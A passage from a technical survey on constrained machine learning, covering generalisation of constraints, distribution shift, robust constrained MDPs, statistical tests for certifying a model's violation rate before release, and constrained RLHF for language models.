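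Without such a bound on the multiplier, learning can be extremely slow. Boero and colleagues give an example in which the learner chooses a number θ to minimise (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0, with a value of 1, but the learner sees only samples of x and sets θ to the smallest one. If x is uniform, 1,000 samples bring the value to within 0.006 of the true value with 95% probability. If small values of x are very rare, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/log N for N samples. For example, if the probability that x is below t is e^(1 − 1/t), the error is within 0.27 for 1,000 samples and 0.14 for a million, again with 95% probability.

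Because of this error, the objective looks better than it could under any feasible solution. The constraint fails only when x is below the smallest sampled value. With 1,000 samples, such values make up at most 0.3% of cases under either distribution, again with 95% probability.

Clipping, a proposed remedy for optimal multipliers that are too large, caps every multiplier at Γ. This is provably equivalent to allowing violations with a penalty of Γ per unit, so the learner relaxes the constraint mainly in the few cases where satisfying it would worsen the objective most. In a curve-fitting example, clipping let the curve violate the limit at some training points but produced a smoother curve with fewer violations on new data.

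However, clipping replaces the requirement with a fixed penalty on each violation. In the example with uniform x, the clipped solution is θ = 2/(2 + Γ), so a cap of Γ = 18 leads to violations in 10% of cases. A cap of 198 reduces this to 1% but multiplies the error term Γζ by 11.

Two further proven results apply to neural networks. The first covers the sample rule, which is hard to carry out with a neural network. With high probability, the network this rule picks breaks the limit in only a small share of new cases, and its objective is near-optimal apart from a fixed approximation error.

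The second result covers the dual method, which developers can carry out approximately. It states that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers has such guarantees. Boero and colleagues stress that "not necessarily every minimizer" has them, and leave a result for all minimisers to future work.

Even the weaker statement can fail, because violations in different cases can cancel out, as they did for models U, V and W. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the models' outputs on them are 4 and 2 for U, 2 and 4 for V, and 0 and 0 for W. The upper limit on the output is 3, and the objective loss is a ninth of the output's squared distance from 3. If both inputs have the same small multiplier, the multipliers are optimal and the only minimisers are U and V, each of which breaks the limit in half of all cases. Violations can cancel out in many ways when every training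 case has its own constraint.

A developer can at least check the trained network on the sample. If the network satisfies the constraint in every sampled case, uniform convergence limits the share of new cases in which it fails. The average product of slack and multiplier over the sample then indicates how much the objective may have suffered.

The experiment tested whether a classifier could predict if a team of AI agents, organised in a given workflow, would solve a programming task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer examples from HumanEval. The constraint required the loss in each case to stay below the 75th percentile of an unconstrained classifier's losses. As the theory predicts, the rarer HumanEval cases received larger multipliers. Compared with the unconstrained classifier, the clipped version changed the test results as follows.

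| Benchmark | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The higher loss on MBPP reduced accuracy only slightly because the classifier mostly became less confident about cases it still got right. Without clipping, nearly all test losses were below 1.5, and the largest were much smaller than those of the unconstrained classifier. The worst cases clearly improved, but this is not a limit that holds with probability one. Even a loss of 1.5 means the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of only 22%.

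A much lower limit might be impossible for any classifier to meet. If the same workflow sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails, the classifier must give one of the two outcomes a probability of at most 50%. Its loss is at least log 2 (about 0.69) whenever that outcome occurs.

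## When deployment differs from training

The guarantees described so far, including those for single cases, apply to the distribution the training sample came from or to the environment in which the agent trained. Either can change after deployment, as when a bank starts to see different applicants or a robot's joints wear out. The possible harm depends on the size of the change and on which part of the problem it affects.

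### How far an expected loss can move

A common measure of size is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q are a distance s apart and the loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1. Then

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) ℓ(z) ≤ s.

Cases z that have become rarer contribute zero or less, so leaving them out never lowers the sum. For the other cases, ℓ(z) is at most 1, and their gains in probability add up to s.

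A chatbot that gives harmful answers to exactly 1% of prompts could therefore give them to 6% after a shift of 0.05. This happens if 5% of prompts, all of which got harmless answers, are replaced by a new kind that always gets harmful ones. No better bound is possible without more information about the change.

A small overall shift can also be a large shift for one group. If the whole shift of 0.05 falls on a group with 10% of the users, half of that group's prompts have changed, and its harm rate could rise from 1% to 51%.

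### Kinds of change

Developers who know what kind of change to expect can often do better than this bound. Sometimes inputs become more or less common, but the right answer for each stays the same. If developers know the new frequencies, they can correct the training averages by counting a case three times if it has become three times as common. This correction makes the estimates noisier, and it can't account for inputs that never occurred in training.

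In other cases only the proportions of groups change. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.5% of English prompts, which make up 90% of prompts, and to 5.5% of prompts in other languages. The average is 1%. If the share of other languages grows to 30%, the average rises to 2%, although the chatbot is no worse in any language. The shift is 0.2, so the general bound is 21%, but the average cannot exceed 5.5% for any mixture of these two groups.

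Outcomes can also become more or less common within a group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives the example of a hospital model trained on 2019 data, before a disease became more common in one demographic group. Suppose the model detects 80% of sick people and gives false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both groups. If the disease still looks the same, these rates don't change, so the model still satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. But demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, can fail. If the share of sick people rises from 10% to 30% in one group and stays at 10% in the other, the first group's rate of positive predictions rises from 17% to 31%, while the other's stays at 17%.

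A deployed model can itself cause a shift, because people adapt to it. For example, a bank might approve everyone with a credit score of at least 600 and see 2% of the 10,000 approved applicants default. Applicants might then learn to raise their scores by 20 points without becoming any better at repaying. If 1,000 more people get approved this way and 8% of them default, the overall default rate rises to about 2.5%. The bank can't detect this problem using data from before it adopted the rule.

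*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives bounds on fairness violations under distribution shift without assuming a particular cause of the shift. Its example is an income classifier trained on demographic data from individual US states in 2014. Such a classifier could be both less accurate and less fair on data from 2018.

### How errors grow over time

In a sequential task, a small change in the transition probabilities can have a large effect, because a single different transition may change everything that follows. To bound the effect, imagine running the old and new environments side by side with the same policy and keeping them in the same state for as long as possible. If the transition probabilities after each action differ by at most ε in total variation, the two runs separate with probability at most ε at each step. They are therefore still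 together at step t with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. After separating, their costs differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected discounted costs differ by at most

Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))].

For ε = 0.01 this gives the following.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total cost | Largest change in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 |
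| 0.999 | 1,000 | 909 |

The usual version of this result is the simulation lemma. As stated in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), the bound is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the average shift in total variation over the states and actions the policy encounters. With γ = 0.99 and a shift of 0.01, the bound is 198, almost twice the largest possible cost. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove a tight bound that grows sublinearly with the shift, like the bound given before the simulation lemma. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement must come from learning better simulators, not from sharper analysis.

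Errors in the costs matter less than errors in the transition model. If every cost is off by 0.01, the total at γ = 0.99 is off by at most 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison, noting that the standard bound for transition-model errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

The two-state CMDP, with γ = 0.9, reaches the bound exactly. An agent that always chooses to stay in L has a cost of 0 in training. If staying in L carries a 1% chance of slipping into R in deployment, the agent's expected cost rises to 0.83. The optimal policy moves with probability 1/11, and its expected cost rises from exactly the permitted 4.5 in training to 4.74 in deployment.

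### Constraints that cover many distributions

One remedy is a distributionally robust constraint, which requires the expected loss to stay within the limit for every distribution in a chosen set. If the set is too large, the constraint can be impossible to satisfy. For example, protecting against every shift of up to 0.05 in total variation generally requires the harm rate on the training distribution to be 5 percentage points below the limit, so no model can meet a 1% limit.

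A more useful set of distributions might allow each kind of case to become at most twice as common. The worst distribution in this set doubles the frequency of the half of cases with the highest loss and drops the rest, so the worst expected loss is the CVaR over the worst 50%. If harm is either 0 or 1, a harm rate of 1% can rise to at most 2%. A CVaR constraint therefore also protects against this kind of shift, but not against cases that never occurred in training.

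If only the proportions of groups can change, imposing the limit on each group separately is enough, because an average can't exceed its largest component. But this requires plenty of data from every group. A developer who can put bounds on the proportions needs less. If non-English prompts will never exceed 30% of the total, the chatbot above has a harm rate of at most 2%.

Giguere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, use such knowledge in a family of algorithms called Shifty. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes the procedure:

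1. Split the training data into two blocks and train a model on one of them.
2. Use the other block to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the model's unfairness in deployment, given the future group proportions or an interval for each.
3. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return no model.

The procedure needs no data from the deployment environment, but it assumes that the groups change only in size. This excludes the hospital's problem, where the disease became more common within a group. A change in the share of women does not affect a constraint that compares approval rates for men and women, but a change in the racial composition of each sex might. Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on census data and on data linking university entrance exams to students' later success. Its models avoided bias under demographic shift, while those of existing methods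 did not.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives guarantees that hold for a range of group proportions, without knowing which will occur. It measures unfairness by how fast the rate of positive predictions changes as the proportions change. In the hospital example, the two groups end up with positive rates of 17% and 31%. Increasing the second group's share by 10 percentage points raises the overall rate by 1.4 points, a tenth of the gap between the groups.

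### Robust CMDPs

A robust CMDP applies the same idea to sequential decisions. The developer chooses a set of possible transition models, the uncertainty set, and looks for a policy that solves

minimise max_P J₀(π, P) subject to max_P Jᵢ(π, P) ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i.

J₀ is the expected cumulative cost to be minimised, the other Jᵢ are the constrained costs, and each maximum is taken over all models P in the set. The worst model for the objective may differ from the worst model for a constraint.

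For arbitrary sets, even computing the worst-case cost of a single policy is NP-hard. Most researchers therefore assume that the set is rectangular, which usually means that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Dynamic programming can then find the worst-case cost of a policy, but the assumption leads to excessive caution. For example, a rectangular set for a drone might have to include a gale from the north at one corner of a building and a gale from the south at the next.

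Ordinary Lagrangian methods can fail here for two reasons. The first is a duality gap, as in the earlier example by Ma and colleagues. This gap can arise because a policy has a different occupancy measure under each model.

The other problem can occur even without a gap. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, construct a problem with only two transition models, one of which is worst for the objective and the other for the constraint. At one bad policy, any small change that improves the objective worsens the constraint by at least as much. The two gradients cancel in the Lagrangian, so an algorithm that follows their sum stops there, even if it has the optimal multiplier. A much better policy exists further away. With γ = 0.9, the bad policy's Lagrangian value is at least 1.69 above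 the minimum, on a scale where total costs range from 0 to 10.

Fixing the multipliers turns an ordinary CMDP into a standard reinforcement-learning task. This doesn't work when deployment may differ from training, because the combined cost has no single worst-case model. Zhang and colleagues prove that a popular class of methods, which choose the best action in each state from current value estimates, can't solve the combined problem in general. They found an exception for R-contamination sets, where each step follows the training model except with a fixed probability, in which case anything may happen. Their solution still requires drawing a policy at random for each episode.

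### The epigraph method and its withdrawn guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid the sum of gradients by treating the objective as one more constraint. The algorithm guesses a value b₀ for the objective cost and looks for a policy that minimises the largest excess,

max(J₀ − b₀, J₁ − b₁, J₂ − b₂, …),

where each J is now a worst-case cost. If the smallest achievable excess is above zero, no feasible policy has an objective cost as low as b₀, so the algorithm raises its guess. Otherwise it lowers it. Each round halves the range of possible values, and eight rounds narrow a range of 10 down to 0.04. Within a round, each gradient step reduces only the cost with the largest excess, so the algorithm never adds conflicting gradients together.

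The paper claimed to give the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust CMDP, but an erratum has since withdrawn the claim. The reformulation is correct, and the search over b₀ works if every round finds a policy with nearly the smallest excess. The error is in the gradient method that is supposed to find this policy.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2026) gives a counterexample with two possible environments. Each has two ordinary states, and the agent doesn't know which of them is dangerous. Action a₂ leads from the dangerous state to a costly one but is harmless in the other ordinary state. Action a₁ always takes the agent to the dangerous state, or keeps it there, at no cost.

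An agent that always picks a₁ is safe, with a worst-case cost of 0.1 that comes entirely from runs that start in the costly state. An agent that always picks a₂ has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But if the second agent occasionally tries a₁, it may move from the harmless state to the dangerous one and then into the trap. Every small change therefore raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent stays stuck near that policy.

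Even when the gradient for each worst-case model points to a possible improvement, an average of these gradients may not. For example, gradients of +1 and −1 average to zero. The faulty proof showed that each gradient points to an improvement and assumed it followed that every average does too.

The 2026 paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even with a rectangular set, and so is deciding whether any feasible policy exists, so a better algorithm can't fully solve the problem. Gradient methods work under extra conditions, for example if every policy has only one worst-case transition model. A developer can arrange this by penalising transition models that are far from the training environment, but the worst case then covers extreme models less fully.

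These results also cast doubt on other guarantees. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, replace the search over b₀ with a fixed weight on the objective. In their tests, this was about two to six times faster than the epigraph method. They claim that their method finds a feasible, near-optimal policy in on the order of 1/ε² steps if the optimal policy stays below every limit by a known margin. This strong assumption fails in both the two-arm and the two-state problem, where the best policy lies exactly on the limit. Without it, they claim a violation of at most ε after about 1/ε⁴ steps. Each step takes little computation for many rectangular sets, so this claim seems incompatible with the hardness result unless the hidden constants can be enormous.

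Ma and colleagues avoid multipliers too. Their algorithm improves whichever constraint is violated, or the objective when none is. Its guarantee allows the objective and the constraints an error proportional to the largest distance between two models in the set, and more training doesn't remove this error. They added the error term after a discussion during peer review exposed a mistake. They acknowledge that an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty should have the same kind of error, so the theorem alone is a weak reason to prefer the robust method.

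The experiments are more favourable. Kitamura and colleagues tested the epigraph method on random problems with five constraints each, using a set of five environments, a rectangular set and a single environment. It quickly found feasible policies with low costs in all three, whereas the Lagrangian method found no feasible policy for the rectangular set. In Ma and colleagues' grid world, where the floor might become slippery after training, their algorithm learned a long, safe route, while the non-robust version took the shortest route.

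A developer can still get a guarantee for an individual policy. If the set of models is rectangular and the problem is small enough, dynamic programming can compute the policy's worst-case costs, whichever algorithm produced the policy. If those costs are within the limits, the policy satisfies the constraints for every model in the set, although it may be far from optimal.

### Safe on one patient, unsafe on others

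In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how well policies satisfy constraints after a shift. They used eight constrained reinforcement-learning algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on a single patient, with separate policies for three types of diabetes and three age groups. Each policy had to keep blood glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. They then tested the policies on patients with different insulin sensitivity and absorption rates.

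One algorithm failed both requirements even on its training patients. The average results of the other seven were in these ranges:

| Measure | Training patients | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range (required: over 80%) | 82.8–89.4% | 74.1–77.7% |
| Risk index (required: below 5) | 3.3–4.8 | 5.7–6.6 |

All seven met both requirements on the training patients and neither on the unseen ones. This was a severe test, since a developer would normally train on more than one patient. The evaluation also used seven-day episodes, while training used single days, which may explain some of the decline.

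Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that predicts the patient's glucose after each likely action and discourages actions with dangerous forecasts. To keep glucose above the clinical limit of 70 mg/dL, the shield penalises actions predicted to bring glucose below 80, which leaves a safety margin of 10 mg/dL. They prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than the safety margin with probability 1 − α, a permitted action keeps glucose above the limit over the forecast period with the same probability.

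Under the theorem, distribution shift is a problem for the forecast instead of the policy, so the forecast has to be reliable for a new patient. Unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecast wrong. The tested program also differs from the one in the theorem. It makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them, and it suspends its forecasts when glucose is already between 60 and 80.

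In some cases the shield helped considerably, raising one algorithm's time in range by 13.5 percentage points to 95% for type 2 patients with an insulin pump. But judged by average results, only six of the eight algorithms met both requirements for type 1 diabetes, five for type 2 with a pump, and three for type 2 without one.

### Choosing the set of possible shifts

A robust guarantee covers only the shifts the developer allowed for. In the two-state CMDP, suppose the developer allows for a slip probability of up to 1%. The robust policy then moves deliberately with probability 8.2% instead of 9.1%, which keeps the expected cost within the limit of 4.5. If the true slip probability is 2%, the expected cost is 4.74 and the policy breaks the limit, as the ordinary policy did at 1%.

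A larger set gives more protection but lowers performance. If no slips occur, the robust policy earns 4.24 instead of the 4.5 the constraint would have allowed. If the set includes slip probabilities above 9.1%, no policy is feasible, because even an agent that never chooses to move will exceed the limit.

*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) shows a similar limit for robot policies that decline to act when their options look too risky. The target was a violation rate of at most 5%. The median rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and between 3.8% and 4.4% under three kinds of shift. But when a parameter called σ went outside the calibration range, the rate rose to 5.4% at σ = 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating for a slightly wider range than expected. This works only if the developer has a good idea of what range to expect.

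Sometimes that knowledge is good enough. *SPiDR* (2025) reports that policies trained only in simulation satisfied their constraints on two real robots without further training. A robot's developer can measure friction and motor delays and build a set around those measurements. The bank has a harder task, because its set must include whatever applicants will do once they know the rule. If it expects them to gain at most 20 points, it can raise the threshold to 620. It will then reject honest applicants with scores between 600 and 620, and people who find a way to gain 30 points will still get through.

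## Testing the trained model before release

Most of the assumptions in the earlier theorems help to predict what training will produce. After training, a developer can measure the finished model's constraint loss on fresh cases. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on strong duality, a rich class of models or convergence, and it covers the single model that people will use.

### A test for one fixed model

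The test has four steps:

1. Before training, set aside a random share of the data as a test set.
2. Train on the rest by any method, then freeze the model and all its settings.
3. Count the violations in the test set and compute an upper confidence bound on the true violation rate. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of possible test sets give a bound below the true rate.
4. Release the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, release nothing.

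The frozen model does not depend on the test cases, so the bound has to hold only for that model instead of a whole class. With 2,000 test cases, the error is 0.027 for a fixed model of any size, whereas the uniform error for a class with a VC dimension of a million was 3.8 even with a million samples.

Suppose that at most 5% of a chatbot's answers may be harmful, and that 80 of its 2,000 test answers are. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives

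upper bound = sample average + √(log(1/δ) / 2N).

With δ = 0.05 this is 0.04 + 0.027, or 6.7%, and the model fails. The exact binomial bound uses the fact that each answer is either harmful or not. It is the rate p at which 80 or fewer harmful answers would have a probability of exactly 5%:

P(Binomial(2,000, p) ≤ 80) = 0.05.

The solution is about 4.8%, so the same model passes on the same data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound because it must hold even for losses that vary as much as coin tosses, and an event with a probability of 4% varies far less. For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact bound is never higher than Hoeffding's. Under the exact bound, a model can pass with up to 83 harmful answers, compared with 45 under Hoeffding's inequality.

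If the test finds no violations in N cases, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. Since ln 20 is about 3, the bound is about 3/N, or 0.15% for 2,000 cases.

A model whose true rate is above 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean that 95% of released models are safe. If a company trains only unsafe models, a few will eventually pass, and every model it releases will be unsafe.

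In a sequential task, each test case is a whole episode. An episode's cost in the two-state CMDP ranges from 0 to 9, so with 2,000 episodes the Hoeffding error is 9 × 0.027, or about 0.25. A policy therefore passes the limit of 4.5 if its average cost is at most 4.25. If the theorem covers only a mixture of policies, a developer can draw one policy from the mixture, freeze it and test it.

### Seldonian algorithms

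Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this test into the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the randomly drawn data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, and g is the amount by which that model exceeds its limit.

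Seldonian algorithms, such as the Shifty algorithms of Giguere and colleagues, usually split the data in two, using one part to find a candidate model and the other to test it. The algorithm looks for a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test, and returns "No Solution Found" if that candidate fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this design to language models.

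Exact bounds can require a lot of data, so Thomas and colleagues also allow approximate ones, such as Student's t-test, and call the resulting algorithms quasi-Seldonian. For the chatbot, the t-test gives a bound of 4.7%, close to the exact 4.8%. But if the test data contain no violations, the sample has no variation, and the t-test gives an upper bound of zero.

One experiment used a quasi-Seldonian algorithm to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new dosing policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm, which only penalised low blood sugar in its objective, often proposed policies that increased it. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. By the 3/N rule, 200 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about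 1.5% on the failure probability.

### Choosing among many candidates

Training usually produces many checkpoints, and a developer may want to test them all. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true rate just above 5%, and each gets its own test set of 2,000 cases. Each checkpoint has about a 4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 58%. On a shared test set the chance is lower if the checkpoints make the same mistakes, but the developer seldom knows how much lower.

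The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. Each checkpoint must then pass at a level of 0.25%, which permits at most 73 harmful answers, so the model with 80 fails.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The developer orders the candidates without looking at the test data, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The developer can release an unsafe model only if the first unsafe candidate in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This works well if the order runs from the most conservative candidate to the least. But if the first candidate fails, the developer can't release any of the others. A third option is to pick one checkpoint using separate validation data and test only that one.

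*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns these corrections into a general method for adjusting a trained model, for example by choosing the risk score above which a chatbot refuses to answer. For each setting, the method computes a p-value, an upper bound on the chance of seeing such a good result if the setting actually broke the limit. For the chatbot with 80 harmful answers, the exact p-value is 0.02. The method then corrects for multiple testing and returns all the settings that pass, if there are any. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them are within the limit, so the developer can use the same data to pick the one that performs best.

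With several constraints, a setting's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the individual constraints. This needs no further correction, because an unsafe setting can pass only if the test for a constraint it violates wrongly passes it.

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image classifier that could either reject an image as foreign or return a set of possible labels. They required it to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to omit the right label from at most 1% of the sets it returned. They used 8,000 calibration images to search about a million combinations of two thresholds. With δ, the allowed probability of breaking these limits, set to 10%, the chosen combination broke them in 10% of 1,000 random data splits, so the method was no more cautious than it needed to be.

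Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, compare Learn then Test with a simple rule that picks the classifier with the lowest measured error. With 12 candidates and a 20% limit on the error rate, the simple rule broke the limit in 53% of runs and Learn then Test in 3%. But their version of Learn then Test also picks the lowest measured error among the candidates that pass, and the candidate with the lowest error always has the lowest p-value. So whenever Learn then Test returns a classifier, it should be the one the simple rule picks. If so, the whole advantage comes from runs in which Learn then Test returned nothing. The one run they show in detail doesn't explain the 53%, because the selected classifier's error was 16.1% on 10,000 cases, well below the limit.

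### Guarantees that hold only on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that permits bolder settings. The method needs a setting λ such that raising it never increases the loss in any case. It picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss on N calibration cases + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

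To see why, suppose the developer could include the next case's loss in the total. All N + 1 cases would be interchangeable, so the expected loss on the next one would equal the expected average over all of them, which is at most α. The developer doesn't actually know that loss, so the method assumes the worst value, B. This can only raise λ, and a higher λ can't increase the loss.

The expectation averages over calibration samples as well as over the next case. With 2,000 cases and a limit of 5%, the method allows up to 99 harmful answers, because (99 + 1)/(2,000 + 1) is just under 5%. If the developer can adjust λ finely enough to get exactly 99, the true rate exceeds 5% for about 49% of calibration samples and 6% for about 2%. Samples with lower true rates offset these in the average, but a developer who calibrates once has only one sample. A fixed-sequence version of Learn then Test would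 allow at most 83 harmful answers, and the true rate would exceed 5% for at most 5% of samples.

The experiments show the same spread. In one, a model marked polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for evaluation, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were over the limit, although some of the spread comes from the small evaluation set.

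Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition on λ, the guarantee can fail so badly that the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with a requirement that the calibration procedure be stable.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to decide how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe. It caps the ratio between the new policy's probability of an action and the safe policy's. Raising the cap from very low to very high moves the resulting policy from essentially the safe one to essentially the new one. The method reweights data from the safe policy to estimate the risk at each cap. It then starts with a very low cap and raises it only while every estimate so far is within the limit. Simply choosing the highest cap whose estimate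 is within the limit would favour caps whose risk was underestimated. The theory assumes that the policy changes but the environment does not.

Some systems use both kinds of guarantee. *CARE* (2026) checks summaries of medical documents. It uses conformal risk control for made-up statements, where it adjusts a single threshold. It uses Learn then Test for omissions because there it adjusts two settings at once.

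### Reused, rare and unrepresentative cases

If a model fails and the developer reads the harmful answers, trains the model to avoid them and repeats the test on the same 2,000 cases, the bound no longer applies, because the new model depends on the test set. If the developer learns only that the model failed, dividing δ among a planned number of attempts is still valid, because the developer can't use that result to target those particular cases in training.

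Adding test cases until the model passes also invalidates an ordinary p-value. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an alternative based on e-values, which work like a bet that the model is safe. The developer starts with one unit of money and, after each case, multiplies the total by

1 + μ(α − loss),

where μ is the stake. If the true rate is at or above the limit α, the expected factor is at most 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The developer can therefore stop and release the model as soon as the total reaches 20.

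Because of this freedom, a model close to the limit needs more cases to pass. With μ = 0.21, about the best stake for a true violation rate of 4%, the chatbot's 80 violations in 2,000 cases leave only 9.5 units. At the same violation rate, it would need about 2,660 cases to pass. A model with no violations would pass after 287.

Rare events require large tests under any method. To show that a rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases without a violation, or about 47,000 if one occurs. Rare but very large losses are even harder to test for. If a run can contain up to 100 harmful events, the Hoeffding error for 2,000 runs is 2.7 events per run, which is far too large to verify a limit of 0.1.

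The test cases also have to be independent and representative of actual use. If 20 users supply 100 prompts each and every user's prompts succeed or fail together, the developer has only 20 independent cases. With no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 14%, instead of the 0.15% that 2,000 independent cases would give. The test also can't detect a later shift in use.

Labelling errors can bias the count. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study tests in which an AI judge labels most of the cases and people label a small sample to measure the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. A model exactly at the 5% limit would then have 9.25% of its answers flagged, so the threshold for the flagged share should be 9.25%. But if people have labelled only 1,000 answers, 40 of them harmful, the judge's error rates are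 uncertain. To allow for this, the formula in *Noisy but Valid* lowers the threshold to about 8.1%, even with 100,000 judge-labelled answers. A model with a true rate of 4% would probably fail despite meeting the limit, because the judge would flag about 8.4% of its answers. More labels from the judge would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is about how often it flags harmless answers.

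### Training candidates that can pass

A test can reject an unsafe model, but the developer still needs a training method that leads to good candidates. With the exact binomial test, 2,000 cases and a limit of 5%, a model's chance of passing depends on its true rate as follows.

| True violation rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99.8% |
| 3.5% | 95% |
| 4% | 66% |
| 4.5% | 24% |
| 5% | 4% |

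Constrained training is useful here even when its guarantee is too weak to rely on. If the limit is 5%, a developer can train against 3.5%, look for the best-performing model that meets this stricter limit, and then use the test to certify it. Similarly, the algorithm from Thomas and colleagues uses the form of the upcoming test to choose a candidate model.

A final test also comes too late to prevent harm during training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) bounds the constraint violation at every update with high probability, up to an error that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs. But the number of runs its theorem requires grows with the size of the network. For a million parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, a sampling tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% failure probability per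 update, the theorem requires about 3.6 billion runs per update.

The paper used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, and both controllers worked on the real machines without further training. The paper acknowledges that these experiments did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. Testing the finished drone controller would be much easier. If it made 300 independent flights under representative conditions without a collision, we could be 95% confident that its collision rate under those conditions was below 1%, whatever the size of its network.

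## Constrained training of language models

The chatbot test works only if someone has labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. During training, a language model produces too many answers for people to label, so developers train a second model to score them and apply the limit to the average score.

They usually do this as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r to their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response y₁ to response y₀ with probability

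1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁))),

so a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons. The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because maximising the learned reward alone tends to make the responses worse.

The constrained version adds a safety score g, where higher means safer:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[g(x, y)] ≥ b.

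Here π is the language model, which draws a response y to each prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their response distributions, averaged over prompts, and β is its weight. Some papers use a cost instead of a safety score.

### The optimal policy

For a fixed multiplier λ and a single prompt, the Lagrangian is, apart from the constant λb,

Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) + λg(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

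To maximise it, define the policy

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) + λg(x, y)) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this equation for r + λg and insert the result into the Lagrangian, the sum becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the only maximiser.

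With a uniform reference model, the KL penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus from the two-arm problem, up to a constant. But here the penalty is already part of the original objective, so getting a unique solution doesn't require changing the objective.

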